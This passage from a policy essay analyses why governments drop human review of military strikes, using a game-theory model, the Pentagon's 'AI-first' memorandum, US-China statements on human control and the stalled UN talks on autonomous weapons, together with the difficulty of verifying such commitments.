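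Time limits on the authority to fire would matter most at the end of a war. Suppose Iran's scattered units had lost that authority after 72 hours unless headquarters renewed it. A unit that had lost contact would have stopped firing within three days of its last renewal, whether or not it heard about the ceasefire. But the attackers could also have stopped Iran's missile fire by cutting its communications for three days. A country that expects to lose its headquarters might accept such a limit for missiles aimed at neighbours' oil plants, but probably not for air defence.

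### Why each side drops its review

A government may think a review step is worth having but still drop it because it fears its rival will drop its own. A simple game shows why. Two governments, A and B, each decide whether to keep a review step in their targeting. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps its review | B drops its review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its review | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
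| A drops its review | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

A does better by dropping its review whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its review and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop their reviews and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping them. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and appeals to good sense don't change it, because each side is already choosing sensibly.

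Secure retaliatory forces can change these incentives. If A cannot disarm B no matter how fast it moves, A gains less from speed. Suppose dropping the review alone is now worth only 2.5. A then prefers to keep its review as long as B does, because it gets 3 when both keep theirs. Both sides keeping their reviews becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice. But both sides dropping their reviews remains an equilibrium, because a side that keeps its review alone still gets only 1.

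Which outcome they reach depends on trust. If A thinks there is a chance p that B will keep its review, keeping its own is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A and dropping it is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Keeping is better only when p is above two-thirds. Secure forces probably also reduce the slower side's loss, because it can still retaliate. If that side gets 1.5 instead of 1, keeping is better for A whenever p is above one-half.

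Repetition can help even without secure forces. Suppose the two sides face the original payoffs every year and value next year at 90 per cent of this one. If each threatens to drop its review for good once it sees the other do so, a side that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival notices and 2 a year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. Cheating leaves it worse off if the rival notices within six years, but better off if the rival takes seven. Six years is a long time to detect cheating, but the threat doesn't deter A if it expects to win a war this year that will end the game.

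Some review steps bring benefits that make up for any disadvantage against the rival, although the game assumes that every step leaves the side using it worse off. An air force that checks identities shoots down fewer of its own aircraft, so it has a reason to keep checking whatever the enemy does. The dilemma arises with steps that mainly protect other people, such as civilians near a target or a nervous government on the other side.

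### The case for speed

In defence against missiles and drones, reviewing each target can take so long that some get through. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers the last 15 kilometres to a base in five minutes. If ten arrive together and one officer takes a minute to review each, five get through. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

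Delaying an attack can also cause deaths, depending on the target. Suppose that one launcher in ten fires during a 20-minute review, and that each missile kills five people on average. The wait then causes an average of 0.5 deaths per launcher. If the review prevents one disaster in every 1,000 strikes, and each disaster would kill 150 people, it saves an average of 0.15 lives per strike. If all lives count equally, the review does more harm than good. But if the target is a warehouse that threatens nobody in the next 20 minutes, the wait causes no deaths and the review still saves an average of 0.15 lives.

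A slower side may also lose the war, and its careful procedures will then protect nobody. Defenders of deliberate delay can answer that most reviews should apply to attacks the enemy might see as escalation, while crews shoot down incoming weapons at full speed. But the boundary is not always clear, because destroying a launcher just before it fires is defence to the people it threatens and an attack on home territory to the launcher's owner.

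### An "AI-first" force

The American government has officially chosen speed. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". He calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and writes that "speed wins". He accepts that fast adoption will bring errors, but holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means a poor match between what an AI system does and what its users want.

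Hegseth argues that AI models are improving at an unprecedented rate and that the United States would waste its lead if soldiers had to work with models months or years old. He counts computing power, private capital and data from two decades of military operations as American advantages that no rival can copy. The memorandum's goal is to have the newest models in soldiers' hands within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Anyone who refuses a data request from the department's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Contracts with AI companies must allow "any lawful use", so a company's own usage rules can't restrict how the military uses its models.

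Most of the delays Hegseth wants to remove are in buying, testing and approving software and in sharing data. Some of them protect nobody, and the unconnected databases in the Minab case did harm. The memorandum doesn't tell commanders to skip reviewing a strike. But it lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and 30 days leaves little time to discover, for example, that a deadline changes a model's advice. It also requires officials to measure "operational cycle time" on all seven of its leading projects, one of which will use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Officers whose superiors measure cycle time have a reason to shorten reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, which Elise Annett and James Giordano wrote for the National Defense University, describes the drive as a change in tools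 and also "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

In the review game, Hegseth is in effect assuming that rivals will drop their reviews whatever the United States does. If he is right, the best reply is for the United States to drop its own. His memorandum does not discuss how rivals might respond to the American decision, or whether they would have kept their reviews if the United States had kept its own.

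Washington has gone further since January. In June President Trump directed the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

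### The rules in December 2026

When they met in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the United States and China had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement does not cover the warning and advice that come before the decision. Biden's own policy was broader, requiring a human "in the loop" for informing nuclear decisions as well as executing them, according to Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

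Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's name for AI. The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

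According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's spoken account, and neither side has explained how it will work. A general approving a list of 1,000 targets in one morning would count as human involvement.

American policy on autonomous weapons rests on Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review. The directive therefore adds delay mainly to the approval of new weapons, and not to the defences that most need speed.

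The directive's terms are in dispute. Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and argued for an update. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

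Diplomats at the United Nations have tried for more than ten years to write international rules on autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which limits arms such as mines and blinding lasers and has 128 member states. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough.

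Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

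The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further talks on autonomous weapons, but its resolutions do not bind governments. More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. The first version called for human control in nuclear decisions, but the final version left that out.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the systems that matter most to this argument. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that find, select and attack targets without human intervention. Maven proposes targets and a person approves them, so it falls outside that definition however little time that person has to decide.

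### What an outsider could check

| Commitment | Form | What another government can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (US and China, 2024) | Leaders' statement | Nothing directly |
| Human involvement in major operations (US and China, 2026) | One official's spoken account | Nothing |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Internal policy | The published text, but not how the Pentagon applies it |
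| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Not yet drafted | Depends on the text |
| Red cards | Allied practice | Allies see it at work, because their own officers take part |

Nuclear arms control relied on things that inspectors could measure. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how inspectors told them apart by counting neutrons, since the two missiles carried different numbers of warheads. AI systems offer no equivalent measurement, and methods for examining what happens inside a model are not yet good enough for experts on both sides to accept the result. An army could show inspectors a review step and switch it off after they left. Even the verified limits on American and Russian nuclear warheads lapsed when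 the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

This weakens the better equilibrium in the review game, because neither side can easily become two-thirds sure of the other. Governments could get closer to that confidence by building delay into hardware. A state that stores its warheads away from its missiles needs hours to fire them, whatever its software does, and inspectors can check that a missile has no warhead. But an enemy who strikes first may catch the missiles unarmed, and a government that loads warheads as a precaution in a crisis will look as if it is preparing to attack.
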